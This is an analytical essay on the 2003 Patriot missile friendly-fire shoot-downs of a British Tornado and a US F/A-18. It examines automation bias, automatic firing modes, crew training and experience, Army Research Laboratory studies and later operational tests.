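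The panel expected future wars to be more demanding than Iraq, with Patriot having to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time. This complicates its advice, because more missiles strengthen the case for automatic fire, but crews also have more reason to identify targets carefully when enemy aircraft are flying among friendly ones. One way to meet both needs would be to let crews choose automatic fire for particular threats and areas when a heavy raid begins. But crews would then have to keep track of changing modes, which seems to have gone wrong on the night White died.

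Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, shared the concern about future wars. He told SpaceNews that he hoped the Army could solve the problem by modifying Patriot, without changing battle planning in ways that would slow future operations. He also thought Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in Iraq.

Raytheon's spokesman, Guy Shields, said the findings confirmed that Patriot had performed as designed. This is a weak defense because the panel's criticism was that the design did not suit the war. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org called the unclassified material "pretty vague", and members of the Board declined interviews with MIT Technology Review. The Army told the magazine in a statement that it was already changing hardware, software and tactics, but did not describe the changes.

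Coyle thought operators could have more say in the decision to fire without slowing it too much. He was probably right about Iraq, where crews seldom faced several missiles at once. Under the heavier attacks that the panel expected, even short checks would add up. The Army would need to test crews against many simultaneous tracks to find out how much control they could exercise.

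## The Army Research Laboratory on automatic operation

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot's operators to have more control over the system, and the Army Research Laboratory asked why they had so little in 2003. Hawley and his staff concluded that the Army had gradually automated Patriot without working out what operators would still need to do, and had then taught crews to trust the automated system. Much of the diagnosis is convincing, but Hawley wrote or co-wrote nearly all the published evidence for it.

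### Vane's question

In 2004, Hawley's director forwarded him Major General Michael Vane's email about boredom and panic, adding only three question marks. Hawley recalls explaining that Patriot crews had "shot down a couple of aircraft they shouldn't have" and that this did not surprise him. He and the director then traveled to Fort Bliss, where Vane asked for a human-factors study.

According to Hawley's 2007 report, Vane had already complained of a "lack of vigilance" among operators, a "lack of cognizance" of what their displays showed and an "absolute trust in automation". The project took its name, Patriot Vigilance, from the first phrase.

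The staff treated the shoot-downs as critical incidents, failures that can expose weaknesses in the organization behind them. They used the classified board files, their interviews and their observation of crews to diagram the causes leading from early design decisions to the two launches. They left it to the accident boards to determine who had erred.

This method can trace an accident to decisions made long before it, but it cannot show how much each cause contributed. The staff were explaining two failures, and Hawley does not describe any comparison with crews who judged correctly. According to Riggs's sources, two batteries from the battalion that shot down the F/A-18, with much the same training and culture, doubted missile symbols and held their fire. Hawley also does not say whether his staff interviewed anyone who had been at the consoles.

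The diagram ends in the same faults that Vane named at the outset, as Hawley points out. The match could mean that Vane was right or that his question influenced the answer.

### What automation left to the crew

The causal model begins with "undisciplined automation", which means automating tasks without properly considering the effect on the remaining operators. Designers give the computer whatever it can do and leave the rest to the operators. Hawley writes that Patriot's developers and testers paid little attention to what these remaining tasks were, whether people could do them and how to train for them. They also did not work out how reliable the crew and the computer would be together.

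The project's first publication, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), explains why the tasks that automation leaves to people can be so difficult. It is a primer for commanders and designers that reviews research on automation in aircraft, factories and nuclear plants. It mentions the 2003 shoot-downs only briefly and does not analyze them, so most of its evidence applies to Patriot by analogy.

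Operators of automatic systems may have too little to do, and even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The tasks left to operators may also not fit together, and someone who takes part in only scattered pieces of a process cannot easily form a mental model of how it turns inputs into results. Patriot's automatic mode combined both problems. A crew could watch for hours and then have less than a minute to decide whether to overrule a classification it had played no part in making.

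Hawley and colleagues also reproduce engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. Semi-automatic mode fits level 5, at which the computer acts if the operator approves, and automatic mode fits level 6, at which the operator has a limited time to veto the action. Although the modes are only one level apart, the choice between them determines whether Patriot fires when its operators are confused, distracted or sheltering from mortar fire.

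Over 25 years the Army added automation to Patriot to deal with faster and more varied threats, and the crew's job gradually changed from operating the system to supervising it. Hawley argues that doctrine, procedures, training and staffing did not keep up with this change.

Hawley cites no design documents to show what the original engineers considered, but he worked on development studies for Patriot from the late 1970s. Those studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and he recalls that the first guidance to units was consistent with that view. On this evidence, the Army understood at least part of the problem in 1984 and later overlooked it.

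### A mode borrowed from Safeguard

Hawley once asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the logic of automatic mode came from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American system for intercepting ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard needed a go-ahead to begin an engagement, and its computer then ran most of the battle.

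Hawley considers that a reasonable choice for Safeguard, which was meant to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft do not fly there, and a missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot fires into lower and more crowded airspace, where the computer is much more likely to mistake one object for another. Hawley calls Patriot's logic "brittle" because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

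Hawley also objects that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which an operator can steer an engagement while the computer keeps running it. The 1987 manual describes somewhat more flexibility. Crews could put areas on weapons hold, set a firing delay or correct a track's identity, and in 2003 they could use automatic mode for ballistic missiles alone. But most of these options must be set in advance and help only a crew that has foreseen the situation. The strongest support for Hawley's complaint is that commanders who wanted a pause in automatic mode had to improvise one by putting launchers on standby.

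The claim that Patriot borrowed its logic from Safeguard rests on one conversation with an unnamed engineer. Safeguard cannot have supplied all of it, because Patriot also needed rules for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. But Hawley's argument about suitability does not depend on where the logic came from. By 2003, Patriot was mainly used against ballistic missiles, as Safeguard had been, and the borrowed logic suited that target but was dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

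### Errors that never reached the crews

According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had exposed Patriot's classification errors before 2003, and software upgrades had not fully fixed them. Information about the errors did not reach crew training, tactics or units' standing procedures. Developers kept looking for technical fixes, such as artificial intelligence and ways to identify an aircraft without a transponder reply.

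The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but Hawley writes that testers never checked this. The assumption was weak because users believed that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with ballistic or anti-radiation missiles, so they had little reason to look for such mistakes.

Hawley is vague about who was at fault. He writes that users either did not hear about the problems or heard and did little. The main failure lay with the developers and testers if users did not hear, and with the air defense branch if they did. The RAF board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had too little training on false alarms, which fits either case.

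### The lessons of 1991

The next link in the model is Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself" and that self-congratulation led to complacency. He recalls anecdotal reports that Patriot, in automatic mode, had close calls with friendly aircraft. Because no Patriot had hit a friendly aircraft, the Army could treat the close calls as evidence that the system was safe, although they were also evidence that the Army had been lucky.

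The Department of Defense's later study of false alarms in the Kuwait theater supports part of this account. At the start of the air war, computers directed the batteries' responses and soldiers had no part in the decision to fire. Patriots began reacting to false targets on 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack in the theater. The Department counted 20 false detections and found two official figures, 22 and 24, for the number of missiles that batteries fired at false targets.

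Because of one of these errors, Alpha Battery of the 2nd Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery, received credit for a first successful Scud intercept on 18 January, when there had been no Scud. The Department found only one document from the time correctly describing that day's missile reports as erroneous. The episode is better evidence for the model than anything Hawley cites about 1991, because it shows how a failure of automation could be mistaken for proof that the automation worked.

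The Department also records that Patriot units revised their procedures and moved to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire, which fits the model less well. But Hawley and colleagues write that Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode". "Manual" and "automatic" may mean different things in the two accounts, or some batteries may have kept the older procedure. The Department's account probably deserves more weight for the Kuwait theater, because its staff searched operational records, while the 2005 primer covers the matter in one sentence.

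The Department does not say when units changed modes. If they changed early, people made the firing decision in many of the engagements that built Patriot's reputation, and those engagements provide little support for automatic mode. The Department found no shots at false targets after 23 January. It presumed that new software and makeshift shrouds that kept stray signals out of the back of the radar had fixed the problem.

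The Army had therefore learned during one war to take the firing decision back from the computer, yet it entered the next with batteries in automatic mode. Complacency may explain this, or the repairs may have made the change of mode seem unnecessary. The second explanation would fit Hawley's complaint that the Army preferred technical fixes, and it would explain why the Army kept the software fix but forgot the lesson about human control.

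### Automation bias at the consoles

Hawley describes a culture in which crews were expected to trust Patriot without question. He adds that drill-based training and the posting of inexperienced soldiers to key positions made this worse. He argues that in combat this led to automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine that leads people to stop checking it or to do whatever it recommends.

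Research on automation supports the idea that good performance leads to this kind of trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of West Point cadets with the general public, cites Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more automation-bias errors with a computer aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Patriot's simulators showed no false tracks, so they were in effect a constantly accurate aid.

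The crews in Kuwait spent weeks watching false missile tracks. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments by Lee and Moray in which trust recovered only slowly after automation failed. They add that systematic faults reduce trust until operators understand the pattern. By that reasoning, crews should have trusted Patriot less by March 2003 than when they arrived. "Absolute trust" is therefore too strong a description, at least for the battalion that Riggs visited. Its soldiers may have distrusted single symbols but believed a track that several batteries reported.

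Automation bias also does not explain the two shoot-downs equally well. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the computer's classification, but under the rules of engagement the symbol and a missing IFF reply were enough to fire. A skeptical crew with the same information might also have fired, so it is hard to separate too much trust in the machine from obedience to the rules.

In the F/A-18 case, too much trust could explain why nobody checked the target's speed or stopped the missiles. It does not explain the order that released them, which by Hawley's own account the tactical director did not mean as an order to fire. "Vigilance" is also a poor name for the problem, because both crews noticed the symbols on their screens but had difficulty judging what they meant.

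Later writing leaves out these differences. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Army investigators found that automation bias was a factor in both shoot-downs, and people "retained final decision authority for firing" each time. That description fits the Tornado engagement if the battery was in semi-automatic mode, but the Ministry of Defence did not say that it was. It conflicts with Hawley's account of the F/A-18 engagement, in which the first available launcher fired by itself.

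### Redesigning the operator's job

The project's first recommendation in October 2004 was to redesign the work of Patriot operators around effective supervisory control. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) described this as redefining operators' roles to provide "meaningful human oversight", by which they meant supervision in practice as well as on paper. They also defined positive human control as requiring that the decision to shoot or hold fire come from conscious problem solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the computer's recommendation.

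The definition filled a gap. Hawley writes that automated air defense systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a legal requirement for positive human control that nobody had clearly defined. Officials could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

Hawley and Anna Mares developed the recommendation in a separate 2006 report on system design. Hawley writes that the Army's manager for Patriot and similar systems had asked for the report so that the air defense community would know "what right looks like". The report reviewed the state of the art in designing for supervisory control, and the project staff then worked with developers and users to turn its ideas into design changes.

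In the 2005 primer, Hawley and colleagues explain the reasoning behind such a design. They divide an operator's work into practiced physical actions, decisions that follow a rule, and problems for which no rule exists. Computers can take over most of the physical actions and many of the rule-based decisions, but people should keep the problems without rules. In Patriot's case, comparing a flight path with the criteria for an anti-radiation missile is rule-based work, but the crew should judge whether Iraq was likely to fire one while coalition aircraft were flying home, and they need a display that gives them the information to do so.

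The primer also says that feedback should be clear and that there should be no doubt about whether the person or the computer is in charge. If a message had warned on 2 April that launchers would fire as soon as they returned to ready, it might have exposed the tactical director's misunderstanding.

The primer also makes a riskier suggestion, flexible automation, which lets operators hand tasks to the computer and take them back as conditions change. It cites experiments in which this worked better than a fixed division of labor. But flexible automation also gives operators more modes to remember, and the tactical director's error on 2 April was losing track of the mode. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, Hawley (1994) had himself noted research showing that such aids create new work, because the operator has to program, engage and disengage them.

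Whether the redesign would be worthwhile depends on how well operators can tell right labels from wrong ones. Suppose, with invented rates, that a better display let them reject half of the computer's false missile labels but also led them to reject a tenth of the true ones. Applied to the 2003 engagements, this gives

friendly aircraft saved = 2 × 0.5 = 1

real missiles let through = 9 × 0.1 = 0.9

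That trade-off is poor if the missiles carry chemical warheads and better if they are heading for empty desert. Operators who rejected true and false labels equally often would only add delay. The Army could measure how well positive human control works by mixing false labels into exercises and recording how often operators reject true labels and false ones.

By 2017, Hawley had come to doubt that people could reliably supervise a complex automated system, which he called in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". He still accepted heavy automation against large missile raids, where operators who intervened too much could be overwhelmed. His later view weakens the first recommendation but doesn't refute it. If people supervise automation poorly, reserving automatic fire for heavy raids would partly address the problem by giving them less to supervise.

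### Were the shoot-downs foreseeable?

Hawley calls the shoot-downs "incidents waiting to happen". His main evidence is a working paper he wrote in 1992, when he concluded that the Army was heading for trouble with automatic mode. He warned system and training developers but says the warnings had no effect. After the 2003 war he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF [Operation Iraqi Freedom]".

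Hawley did not publish the 1992 version. He and his co-authors developed the 2005 primer from it, but they wrote the primer after the shoot-downs and drew on newer research, so it cannot show what he had predicted.

Hawley's 1994 research note is a better check because the Army released it nine years before the war. Hawley, then working for a contractor, warned that "clumsy" automation could leave operators unaware of the situation and let their skills decay. He wrote that they might notice abnormal events late and take too long to act. He named Patriot as a system whose operators had become supervisors and wrote that the drawbacks would be most apparent in critical events. Several sentences from the note reappear almost unchanged in the 2005 primer, which supports his claim that the primer's core argument dates from the early 1990s.

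In the 1994 note, Hawley warned that Patriot crews might struggle in an emergency, but he did not predict friendly fire or mention that the computer might label a friendly aircraft as a missile. Nor did he advise against automatic mode. He considered automation essential because crews had so little time to make decisions, and he proposed a simulator for studying how people should work with it. He justified the research partly by how little anyone knew about the effects of these systems on operators.

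*Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985), written for an Army research institute, addressed the division of work between people and computers. Human-factors researchers also widely discussed the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 1988 shoot-down of an Iranian airliner by the Navy cruiser USS Vincennes. Hawley's staff reviewed some 20 years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot and found no mention of either case, nor any discussion of supervisory control or inadequate training. Hawley wrote the 2007 report partly to explain how his profession had missed these issues, but he did not mention his own 1992 warning in it.

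Hawley usefully distinguishes between predicting the kind of error people will make and predicting when or how often they will make it. The published record supports him, at least in general terms, that the kind of error was predictable, but it does not show that the incidents were "almost inevitable", as he says Vane saw them. If mistakes occurred independently at the rate seen in Iraq, two in 41,000 sorties, a war with the same number of sorties would still have about a 14 percent chance (e⁻²) of having none. Hawley accuses the Army board of hindsight bias for blaming the tactical director, but his own description of the incidents as waiting to happen is open to the same charge.

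Later warnings were more specific. The pre-war tests had exposed classification errors in Patriot itself, and a battery had fired at a false track before the loss of the Tornado. By then, commanders could see that Patriot could fire at something that was not a missile, even without a theory of automation.

The rest of the case is harder to judge because Hawley advised on Patriot during its development, warned about automation, led the inquiry and then wrote its history. The RAF board and the Defense Science Board also criticized crews' trust in the system, but nobody outside the project has published support for the Safeguard story or for the claim that developers neglected the operator's role from the start. The Army could settle what Hawley foresaw by releasing the 1992 paper, but testing his explanation of the shoot-downs would require the classified board files.

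## The Army Research Laboratory on training and crew experience

In October 2004 the Army Research Laboratory also advised the Army to reconsider how much expertise a Patriot crew needs. Hawley's team had found crews who were good at routines but unprepared for situations that called for judgment. The team attributed this partly to training that rewarded correct procedure and partly to personnel practices that put junior soldiers at the consoles and moved them on before they became experts.

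### The standard the Army board criticized

Hawley and colleagues quote the Army board, which criticized Patriot training for its "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, explain that the board meant Table VIII certification, the entry level for Patriot crews. A table is a group of tasks and exercises that soldiers complete before moving on to harder ones. People whom the Laboratory interviewed often called Table VIII a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares therefore distinguish a certified crew, which has passed the Army's checks, from a qualified one, which can cope with a confusing air battle.

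The Army's air defense school had raised the same concern before the Laboratory's project began. In a September 2003 information paper, the school warned that units' focus on Table VIII limited their ability to carry out their missions. It also said that soldiers had minimal knowledge of the data they load into Patriot at start-up and of how those data affect the air battle. The criticism carries some weight because the school had an interest in defending the training it helped to run, but the paper lists the problems without describing the evidence for them.

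Hawley and Mares describe how the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery, certified its soldiers. In every block, soldiers needed a "Go" rating on each task for their position and had to fight a simulated air battle as part of a crew.

| Block | Tables | Deadline after arriving in the unit | Simulated air battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | I–IV | 90 days | Low intensity (difficulty level 5) |
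| Intermediate | V–VIII | 180 days | Medium intensity (level 11) |
| Advanced | IX–XII | 270 days | High intensity (level 16) |

The program dates from after the war, so units may have trained differently in 2003. Hawley and Mares praised its structure, and it went beyond rote drills. But a battle can become more intense without becoming more ambiguous, and a crew could progress from a few missiles to a great many without ever seeing a false missile symbol. Hawley and Mares thought that a Table VIII crew could handle situations in which things were what they appeared to be, but might struggle when they were not.

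### What a drill scores

The Tornado engagement shows that a crew can follow a procedure correctly and still make a terrible mistake. The checklist in the middle column below is invented, but the events come from the Ministry of Defence summary.

| What the crew saw | What a drill might score | What judgment required |
|---|---|---|
| A missile symbol coming straight at the battery | Did the operator notice and report it promptly? | Do the track's speed and descent suit a missile, or an aircraft coming in to land? |
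| No IFF reply | Did the operator send the query correctly? | Could this be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder? |
| A track that met the conditions for self-defense | Did the crew launch in time? | Is Iraq likely to have fired such a missile, and can the crew safely watch the track for longer? |

The crew would probably have passed the drill because it had followed the rules of engagement. A crew that kept watching might have lost marks for being slow, even though waiting might have saved the Tornado.

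According to Hawley and colleagues, the Army taught crews to fight an air battle in much the same way as it taught them to pack up, move and set up a battery. Moving a battery follows a fixed order of steps, so an evaluator can time the crew and count its mistakes, but an air battle has no set order. One good crew might first check a suspicious track's speed while another first calls a neighboring battery, and both could reach the right decision. Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee could meet every task standard in turn and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole.

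Unit evaluations hid this weakness. Hawley writes that the evaluations scored only routine drills, so crews who did well, and their commanders, believed the crews were ready for combat. Still, the drills probably helped crews engage the nine Iraqi missiles, when the symbols were correct and speed mattered.

### The remedy proposed in 2006

Hawley and colleagues wanted soldiers to master the routines first and then learn to handle situations the routines did not fit. This requires a mental model, an understanding of how the system works that lets operators predict the effects of their actions. People without one can follow instructions while everything goes as expected, but often do not know what to do when it does not. On 2 April, for example, a tactical director who had a good mental model and knew the batteries' mode would have predicted that bringing the launchers to ready would fire them.

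Mental models also affect how quickly people can decide. Drawing on work by the psychologist Gary Klein, Hawley and Mares write that experts under time pressure usually recognize a pattern, recall what they did when they last saw it and imagine how the same action would turn out now. They rarely list and compare options. An expert might therefore make good use of the minute that the Patriot crew had in the Tornado incident, but an operator who has seen too few patterns can make a fast mistake through the same process.

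To learn more patterns, crews need what psychologists call deliberate practice, which means working on difficult cases under an expert who watches closely and corrects them. Much of the unit training the Laboratory's staff observed was closer to free play, in which crews ran through a scenario with little supervision. Hawley and colleagues add that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees start to recognize it and play to win. They also criticize instructors who protect trainees from mistakes, since people learn quickly from failure.

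The Defense Science Board had asked for training with surprises that crews were not told about beforehand. Hawley and colleagues agreed, but warned that replaying the events of 2003 would not be enough. If every course includes a Tornado that looks like an anti-radiation missile, crews will learn to spot that case and treat it as routine. Instructors need to vary the surprises so that crews learn to notice when something does not fit, whatever the cause.

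Hawley and colleagues also wanted developers to tell crews how reliable the software was, why it failed and in what situations, so that crews would know when to trust it and when to question it. They cite research suggesting that people can manage imperfect automation if they know its faults, but that automation less than 75 percent reliable is worse than none. In 2003, 82 percent of Patriot's acknowledged engagements were against real missiles, but that figure leaves out the many false tracks at which crews did not fire. Whether Patriot met the threshold depends on whether those tracks are counted.

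Hawley and colleagues wanted instructors to explain after each exercise why a decision was good or bad, as well as whether it was right, because a poor decision can have a good result. A crew that fires at a symbol without checking it may destroy a real missile, and a review that looks only at the result will teach the crew to keep firing without checking. They also wanted the Army to judge crews by their performance in standard scenarios of known difficulty, and to end a course when trainees reached the required level rather than on a fixed date.

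The Army Research Laboratory left open whether soldiers should learn on Patriot's own equipment at all. Beginners on a manual system can start with simple jobs and work up to hard ones, but on an automated system the computer does much of the work, so they may get little practice. The alternative was to start them on a less automated simulator.

The Navy had faced similar problems after the Vincennes shoot-down. It concluded from more than ten years of research that operators needed practice in adapting to ambiguous situations and that crews had to train as teams. This precedent makes the Laboratory's remedy more plausible. In 2006, however, the Laboratory had not yet tried the remedy on Patriot crews, so the case for using it on Patriot rested on research in other fields and on what the staff had seen at Fort Bliss.

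### Eight months or thirty-one

Hawley and colleagues compared how long it took to prepare American Patriot operators, Israeli Patriot officers, and the controllers who direct US air traffic between airports. The American Patriot figures are estimates from conversations with experts, who did not all agree.

| Job | Time to qualify | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months | About 4 months of Patriot instruction, then as little as 4 months on the job |
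| US Patriot tactical control assistant | About 9 months | 19-week course, then as little as 4 months on the job |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months | Several courses, separated by service in a unit |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then an apprenticeship of 2 to 3 years |

More than half of the American assistant's course dealt with maintenance, which left less than ten weeks for learning to fight an air battle. Israeli operators trained only on the air battle, took regular practical exams after certification and came off alert duty automatically if they failed one. At the air traffic academy, two instructors worked with each trainee, one as a mentor and the other to check particular skills.

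The gap in preparation time was much wider for officers than for assistants. An Israeli soldier could qualify as a senior assistant in as little as ten months, close to the American nine. But during alerts Israel staffed the control van with three officers, each with at least 31 months of preparation. Some of that time went to general officer training and other duties, so they had spent less time than that practicing at the consoles. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that Israel's training or the air traffic service's was the right length.

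Hawley and colleagues also cite an estimate by the design researcher Donald Norman that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert at any complex activity. An officer who spent every working hour practicing for eight months would get about 1,670 hours, a third of that total. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours, and Hawley and colleagues concede that it depends on what one means by an expert. The estimate is too rough to set the length of a course, but it suggests that eight months is short.

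### Junior soldiers in key positions

A longer course would not have made up for the crews' inexperience. Hawley writes that the air defense branch tended to put inexperienced people in the battery's ECS and the battalion's ICC, the two places where crews decide whether to fire. Israel, by contrast, chose its tactical directors from experienced ECS crews and gave them six more weeks of training.

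Hawley says the Army reduced both the experience and the training of its crews after the 1991 Gulf War, but he gives no figures. If he is right, the Army cut back on preparation while new software was making the system more complex. He adds that before 2003, unit training focused on certifying crews for the duty rotation. This gave commanders a reason to stop at the minimum, since a newly certified crew filled a place on the roster as well as an expert one.

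Soldiers also moved on too soon. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley described Patriot units as turbulent. He attributed some of the turnover to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some to routine moves, and a considerable amount to the normal workings of the Army's personnel system. He did not say how long a soldier typically stayed at the consoles.

The length of a posting can matter more than the length of a course. If operators arrive at a steady rate,

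share of experienced operators = (time in post − time needed after arrival) ÷ time in post.

Suppose a soldier needs two years to become an entry-level expert and spends the first five months at school, which leaves 19 months of learning after arrival at a unit. If postings last 24 months, an invented figure, each soldier is experienced for only the last five, so 21 percent of operators are experienced at any time (5 ÷ 24). Adding three months to the course raises the share to 33 percent (8 ÷ 24), while adding a year to the posting instead raises it to 47 percent (17 ÷ 36).

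Hawley and colleagues suggested following Army aviation, where warrant officers can spend their whole careers as expert pilots while commissioned officers move on to staff jobs and command. A similar career path would have kept skilled Patriot operators at the consoles. Hawley and Mares suggested teaching teamwork directly where crews could not stay together, and cited a study of Army aircrews in which training in coordination worked as well as keeping the same people together.

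### "Fully trained" or inexperienced?

The RAF board said the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, while The Times called it inexperienced. The Army's certification system helps explain the difference. In the battalion that Hawley and Mares describe, a soldier had to reach Table VIII within 180 days of arriving, so a crew could have completed all the required training with only a few months of practice.

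The RAF's description is good evidence of the crew's formal status, but the evidence that they were inexperienced is weaker. The Times cites British defence sources when it states that the crew had no training on the specific threat from Iraq, but it gives no source for calling them inexperienced. Neither account specifies how long the soldiers had served at the consoles.

The Tornado case therefore supports the Laboratory's criticism of the content of crews' training more than its criticism of their inexperience. More years of training on generic threats might not have changed the decision. The F/A-18 case is no clearer, because Hawley does not say how experienced the tactical director was. The false tracks in Kuwait had also given the battalion's soldiers some useful experience that their simulators had not.

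### The 2007 demonstration

The Laboratory tested its proposals in 2007, working with the Army's air defense school. Hawley (2007), in *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery*, reported on the trial in the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery. According to Riggs, this battalion had shot down White's F/A-18, although many of its soldiers had probably left by then.

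Hawley's Armed Forces Journal article describes the problem the team was trying to fix. Soldiers practiced in their units on training software built into Patriot equipment. They could then go to a facility that simulated the other units and headquarters involved in a decision to fire. Staff there often found that crews needed extensive remedial training before they could use the facility's advanced features. The team concluded that the built-in software did not suit the middle of the training sequence, when soldiers were supposed to acquire the skills needed at the facility.

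For this middle stage, the team provided separate training equipment, prototype lessons and instructors who were expert Patriot soldiers. The instructors used deliberate practice, which the team considered the most important part of the demonstration. The team wanted to learn what training for expertise would look like, how well it would work and how people would receive it.

Hawley writes that the results were positive on all three points, but the article gives no scores, number of crews or comparison group. The demonstration showed that the Army could build such a course and that soldiers would accept it. It is harder to judge whether the course worked better than ordinary training, because crews who get extra hours and expert attention may improve whatever the method. A fair test would give other crews the same hours of ordinary training and then put both groups through unfamiliar scenarios.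 The Laboratory was also reporting on a course it had helped design. In September 2007 Hawley reasonably called the demonstration "a tentative first step".

### Can training make people reliable monitors?

Hawley later doubted that people can reliably supervise automation, and by 2017 he was also no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for the crew of a nearly autonomous weapon.

This doubt went further than the 2006 report but did not contradict it, since Hawley and colleagues had already written that even well-prepared operators might not be able to judge when to trust the computer. In 2017 Hawley still listed a high level of expertise, built through "tough cases", among the requirements for using such systems safely. He seems to have thought good training was necessary but not sufficient.

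Training is more likely to improve judgment than alertness. It can teach a soldier that a descending aircraft may look like a missile, but it can't make it easy to watch a quiet screen for hours. The crews' main difficulty in 2003 was judgment, so better training could have helped even if Hawley is right about alertness.

Hawley and colleagues pointed to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as places where people work very reliably in complex conditions. But air traffic controllers practice their skills every day by directing aircraft, whereas a Patriot crew may serve for years without a real engagement. Controllers' reliability shows what long preparation can do for people who actively do a job, but it is weaker evidence about people who mostly watch a computer do it.

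The Army could test this by having crews monitor an almost empty screen for several hours before an ambiguous track appears. It could then compare their decisions with those of rested crews who had the same training. If the tired crews did much worse, shorter shifts or a different division of work between crew and computer would help more than more training.

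## Operational tests of Patriot before and after 2003

Operational tests could show whether the faults identified by the inquiries into the 2003 shoot-downs persisted after the Army changed Patriot. In mock battles in 2006, crews testing software that the Army had written partly in response to the shoot-downs again engaged friendly aircraft. Four operational tests between 2006 and 2017 also showed that crews needed better training than the Army gave them.

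### How testers add friendly aircraft

In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use a weapon under conditions meant to resemble combat, whereas a developmental test mainly checks whether the equipment meets its specifications. The Army runs its own operational tests of Patriot, and the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the plans and reports on the results each year.

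Patriot tests usually combine live missile firings with simulated battles. The firings show whether an interceptor can hit its target, but there are few of them, and everyone involved knows the target is hostile. To test whether crews shoot at the wrong aircraft, the Army connects a flight mission simulator to a real battery. The simulator supplies artificial targets, and soldiers at their usual consoles respond to the resulting tracks. According to DOT&E's 2005 entry, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, testers can load the system with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

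For years the Army's simulation equipment was poorly suited to reproducing the 2003 shoot-downs. The Army had only one simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time, but the loss of the F/A-18 involved two batteries and an ICC. In 2006 DOT&E asked the Army to make its simulators model IFF, which suggests that they could not yet properly represent a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, like the Tornado. The recommendation was still open in DOT&E's 2012 entry but was no longer listed as open in 2013.

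### Human-factors assessments before the war

The public record contains little evidence for checking Hawley's statement that tests before 2003 had exposed Patriot's classification errors. Patriot had a major operational test in 2002. DOT&E wrote in *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System* (2004) that both this test and the Iraq war had revealed "significant problems", but did not describe them. The office also said it still did not have enough data from the war for a full evaluation, although the Defense Science Board's panel had finished its work in June 2004.

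Hawley writes that many of the crews' difficulties in Iraq had begun to appear in earlier test results. Testers usually dismissed them as isolated training issues that the Army's schools or the units could fix later, but in most cases nobody fixed them.

Hawley thought the Army's human-factors specialists were partly responsible because their methods did not change as Patriot did. When the Army formally set up the MANPRINT program in the mid-1980s, assessors of Patriot concentrated on controls, displays and symbols, and collected experienced users' opinions through questionnaires and interviews. These methods suited the early Patriot, which was only a step beyond Hawk, the missile system before it. Later upgrades turned operators into supervisors of a computer, but the assessments stayed much the same.

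The program also split its work into separate subjects, such as equipment design, staffing and training, with no effective way to combine them. One specialist could find that the missile symbol was easy to read, and another that crews responded to it correctly, without either having to ask how a crew would know that the symbol was wrong. Hawley adds that the contractor, the developers and the Army's testers overlooked or played down the same problems.

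### The Fire Coordination Center

The Army developed Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a major release of Patriot software, to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. The main operational test began in August 2006 with simulated battles at Fort Bliss. The Army then tested Patriot's links with other systems in Colorado. In October and November, crews fired at two ballistic missile targets and a cruise missile target and hit all three. They also operated the equipment in the field for a sustained period, and more simulator runs followed in early 2007.

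The Army also used the test to try out a Fire Coordination Center, a new control center in the battalion's command post similar in concept to the combat information center on a Navy Aegis cruiser. If it succeeded, the decision to fire would move from the ECS and ICC to the new center. Hawley saw the trial as an implicit admission that leaving engagements to two people in a van was "no longer viable". The trial had to show that the center gave crews a better understanding of the air battle and could act quickly enough.

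Moving the decision to battalion level would have helped only if the new center had information that the batteries lacked, such as tracks from airborne radar. Otherwise it could have repeated the batteries' mistake, as the ICC did on 2 April 2003. It also could have done little for a battery without a data link, like the one that shot down the Tornado. The Navy's arrangement did not guarantee against such mistakes either, since the Vincennes was an Aegis cruiser with the same kind of center.

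Hawley does not report a result for the trial. He thought the crews were too poorly prepared for it to be a sound test of the center, but he still listed the center among the promising changes.

### Poorly prepared crews

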